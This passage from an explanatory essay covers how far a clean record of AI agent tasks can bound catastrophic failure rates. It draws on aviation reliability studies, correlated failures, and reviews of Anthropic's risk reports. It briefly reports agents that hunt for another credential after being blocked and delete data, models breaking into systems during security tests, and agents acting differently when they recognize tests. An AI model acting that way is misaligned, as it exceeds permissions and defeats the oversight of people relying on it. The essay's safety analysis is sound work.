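| An outsider misleads an agent or plants a hazard | Computer security | The outsider can change methods |
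| A criminal sends an agent to break into a company | Computer security, for the company | The agent is doing what its user wants |
| A blocked agent looks for another way through | Neither alone | The barrier faces a search, but developers can change the searcher |
| Agents pass bad instructions to one another | Neither alone | Errors spread as in an attack, possibly without an attacker |

The same accident can fall under more than one row. PocketOS's agent misunderstood what it was deleting, which is a reliability problem, but it was able to delete it because it searched for another credential after the first one failed. Railway's delay on deletions helps against both problems. A rule against using unfamiliar credentials would help only if the agent still followed it after several failed attempts.

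Few of the real-world incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalog involved an agent leaving its assigned scope, so most known accidents still resemble ordinary bugs. That could change as models become more persistent and work on longer tasks.

Barriers against agents searching for loopholes, like barriers against attackers, are better measured by the effort needed to get through them than by the time it takes. A developer can measure this effort by giving a persistent model a task with no permitted solution in a sealed environment, putting the barrier in its way, and seeing how much work it takes to get through. Anthropic has added a test with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks. OpenAI is working on reducing the searching itself by rewarding models in training for recognizing that a task is impossible and stopping.

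## What a record of small failures says about catastrophic ones

Most known agent accidents resemble ordinary bugs, which developers can make rarer by fixing them. But the argument from software insecurity is ultimately about catastrophes, such as an agent error that destroys the records of thousands of companies at once. There are too few accidents of that size to study, so forecasters have to rely on smaller accidents or on the absence of large ones.

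### What a clean record rules out

Suppose every task has the same chance p of ending in a catastrophe, and the tasks are independent. The chance of finishing n tasks without a catastrophe is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

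A million tasks without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a rate of up to three catastrophes per million tasks. If people gave agents a billion tasks a day, that rate would mean up to 3,000 catastrophes daily.

| Clean tasks so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Catastrophes this allows at a billion tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 3 a day |
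| 1 trillion | 3 per trillion | about 1 a year |

Heavier use produces evidence faster, but it also creates more chances to fail. After T days without a catastrophe at any steady volume of use, the upper bound is 3/T catastrophes a day. If a developer replaces a model after 90 days, that model's own record cannot rule out a catastrophe every 30 days, however many people used it.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same limit in terms of prediction. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. The chance of m more hours without failure is then n/(n + m), which is 1 in 2 when m equals n and 1 in 11 when m is ten times n.

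### Testing for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

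Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for failures this rare. In their example, a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. Testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and they would need several failures for a good estimate.

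Fixing bugs during the tests and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

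Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software had reached such extreme reliability, even if it had.

Each repair also creates uncertainty, because there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

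The number of tests required is less of an obstacle for agents than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could pass the necessary tests in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers can similarly speed up testing by running thousands of agents in parallel on simulated tasks. But the simulations have to resemble real use closely, and someone has to recognize every failure. Testing agents in real use removes the need for realistic simulations, but a catastrophic failure would then cause real harm.

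For existential risks, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that society might want a failure rate of one in a trillion hours, though they call such targets speculative. To show by the 3/n rule that they meet that target, a million agents would have to run day and night for about 340 years without a failure.

### What engineers use besides testing

Commercial aircraft are very safe even though nobody tests them for a billion hours before their first flight. Their designers rely mainly on understanding how the aircraft work.

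Engineers begin with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. In one method, they go through each output and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what would happen if an output were a lie. Engineers then try to remove each hazard. If they cannot remove the fuel for a fire, for example, they might add a system to put out the fire, and then have to consider how that system could fail.

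They also keep the parts that prevent disasters small and separate from everything else, so that people can check them thoroughly. *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform* (Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito, 1991) recommended building control computers only from techniques that mathematics could describe completely, even if that meant giving up more powerful techniques that engineers could analyze only through simulation and testing. AI models are an extreme case of the kind of technique the paper rejected.

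Finally, engineers set out their reasons for believing a system is safe in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this argument has already made engineers 95% confident that the system has no relevant faults, n hours without a failure can justify expecting about 10n more. Engineers might test for 10,000 hours, put a few copies into service for a total of 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify wider use.

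This gradual approach would suit AI agents well, but it requires initial confidence that nobody can yet provide. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand AI models well enough, because training produces behavior that developers cannot trace to a design. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with several layers of simpler protection, such as a delay on deletions. A simple guard against damaging emails is harder to build, because recognizing one requires interpreting its content, which might take another AI model.

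### How the worst accidents can differ from ordinary ones

#### New powers and permissions

The 3/n bound applies only to tasks like those already in the record. Suppose only 100 of a million clean tasks involved live customer data. For that kind of task, the bound is 3%, not three in a million. If a company gives its agent control of payments for the first time, there are no relevant past tasks, so the record provides no bound.

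Break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests show how much an incident rate depends on the choice of tasks. The company's first search covered only runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found four incidents, or one in 120 million, and nothing else as severe. This rate is about 2,500 times lower, but most of the difference probably comes from including runs in which a model had no opportunity to break into anything.

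#### Failures that coincide

Suppose 1,000 companies each use an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day across all the companies, and ten or more will happen on the same day about once in nine million days. But if the agents share a model and always fail together, all 1,000 companies will have a failure on the same day about once in 1,000 days, and none will on the other days. In both cases each company has a failure every 1,000 days on average, so no company can tell from its own record which danger it faces.

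CrowdStrike's faulty update caused this kind of common-cause failure in ordinary software. Agents could fail together because of a model update, a change to a tool they all use or a misleading web page they all read. A backup agent would be little help if it used the same model and made the same mistake.

Shared causes also weaken the evidence from a record without failures. If the danger is a change that reaches every agent at once, such as an update, each day is closer to a single test than to a million independent ones, even if agents complete a million tasks that day. A year without such a failure then gives an upper bound of 3/365 on its daily probability, which still allows about three failures a year.

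Companies could use models from different developers, but this may provide less protection than they expect. Engineers have tried a similar method with ordinary software, having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming that such versions fail independently. Testing this assumption for extremely rare failures would take as long as testing the whole system. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different AI companies tend to get the same simple questions wrong.

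#### Rarer but worse failures

An agent can fail less often and still do more damage. Suppose an older agent causes a $1,000 loss once in 1,000 tasks, while its replacement causes a $1 million loss once in 100,000. The replacement fails a hundredth as often, but its average loss is $10 per task instead of $1. In a trial of 10,000 tasks, the older agent would probably fail about ten times, while the replacement would have a 90% chance of no failures.

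A good record can also encourage people to take more risks. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes research on how organizations grow complacent during long periods without accidents. Staff find quicker ways of working and gradually stop following procedures. These shortcuts may do no harm until an emergency requires everyone to act together and the staff are no longer prepared. Similarly, a company whose agent has worked well for a year might stop reading the agent's requests for approval.

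Sometimes a quiet period helps cause the failure. Williams and Yampolskiy cite early adaptive controllers, which adjusted their own settings while running a machine. When the machine ran smoothly, the controller received too little information to keep its settings accurate, and they drifted. After a long stable period, the machine would suddenly start swinging back and forth. The swings gave the controller the information it needed to correct its settings, and the machine became stable again.

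An agent's clean record may also mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this as a limitation of its own assessment. The 3/n bound assumes that tests are a fair sample of later use, and running more tests of the same kind would not correct for an agent that can tell them from real work.

### What small failures can reveal

Investigators can learn a lot about large failures from small ones. After a Chicago hospital lost its entire pharmacy database overnight, staff had to reconstruct patients' medication records from paper printouts at the nurses' stations. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) reports that the investigators, Richard Cook and Michael O'Connor, described accidents as "signals sent from deep within the system" about its potential for disaster. One accident can show an investigator that a hospital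 depends on a single database, which might go unnoticed through thousands of uneventful days.

Aviation systematically uses such signals. The rules require that no single fault can cause a catastrophe, so a fault usually shows up first as a minor incident. Airlines report incidents promptly, investigators look for causes, and regulators can order repairs for every aircraft of the same type. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which this process makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

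Layers of protection also make it possible to estimate the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose three separate barriers each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one dangerous action in a billion. A few thousand tests of each barrier are enough to estimate how often it fails, so nobody has to wait for a billion dangerous actions.

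The weak point is again the assumption that the barriers fail independently. If one in 1,000 of the first barrier's failures has a cause that also defeats the other two, a dangerous action will get through about one time in a million, 1,000 times as often as the calculation predicted. Three barriers that rely on the same AI model could easily share such a cause, while a deletion delay, a separate backup and a person's approval are less likely to share one.

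Fixes for small accidents can prevent large ones too. An agent that cannot use the credentials for a live database cannot delete any of its records, whether one or a million. A daily spending limit of $1,000 would have stopped nearly all of the $441,000 cryptocurrency payment caused by a unit error. But 1,000 agents making the same mistake on the same day could still spend $1 million, so each agent's limit has to be combined with a limit on their total spending.

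These fixes work best when a catastrophe would be a larger version of past accidents, involve the same permissions and leave time to reverse the damage. They are much less useful against harm that has no smaller version or that nobody can undo, such as a death or the release of a dangerous secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly think that learning from failures suits new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but cannot be the main protection against irreversible disasters. They still see value in looking for near misses in those cases.

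The 2026 break-ins were warnings of this kind. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), they led Anthropic to raise from "very low" to "low" its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organization's systems or decisions. The company also changed its security and training practices.

However, some warning signs were older. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already described its models' biased reasoning and recklessness in the reports it publishes with new models. Small failures had revealed the causes, but Anthropic had not fixed them well enough by the time a model with strong hacking skills reached the open internet.

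### How long a good record lasts

A clean record is less useful if agents have avoided catastrophe only because they were not capable of causing one. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models carried a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

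The reviewers also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but removed nothing.

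If limited capability keeps the risk low, a good record may stop being informative as soon as a more capable model arrives. An agent that has never moved money out of a bank because it could not get past the bank's checks provides little evidence about what it would do if it could. Fixing ordinary bugs would not change this, because nobody has observed the agent when it was able to get past the checks.

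In its report, Anthropic argues partly from experience with earlier models, which is reasonable if a new model resembles them. It also warns that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. A year earlier, it had judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic extended that judgment to future models only within stated limits.

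Those limits may now apply sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. If it is right, a record that would once have stayed relevant for a year might now stay relevant for about six months.

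Tests of what models can do may give earlier warning than accident counts, because a model can become capable of serious harm before it causes any. But the results can be hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.
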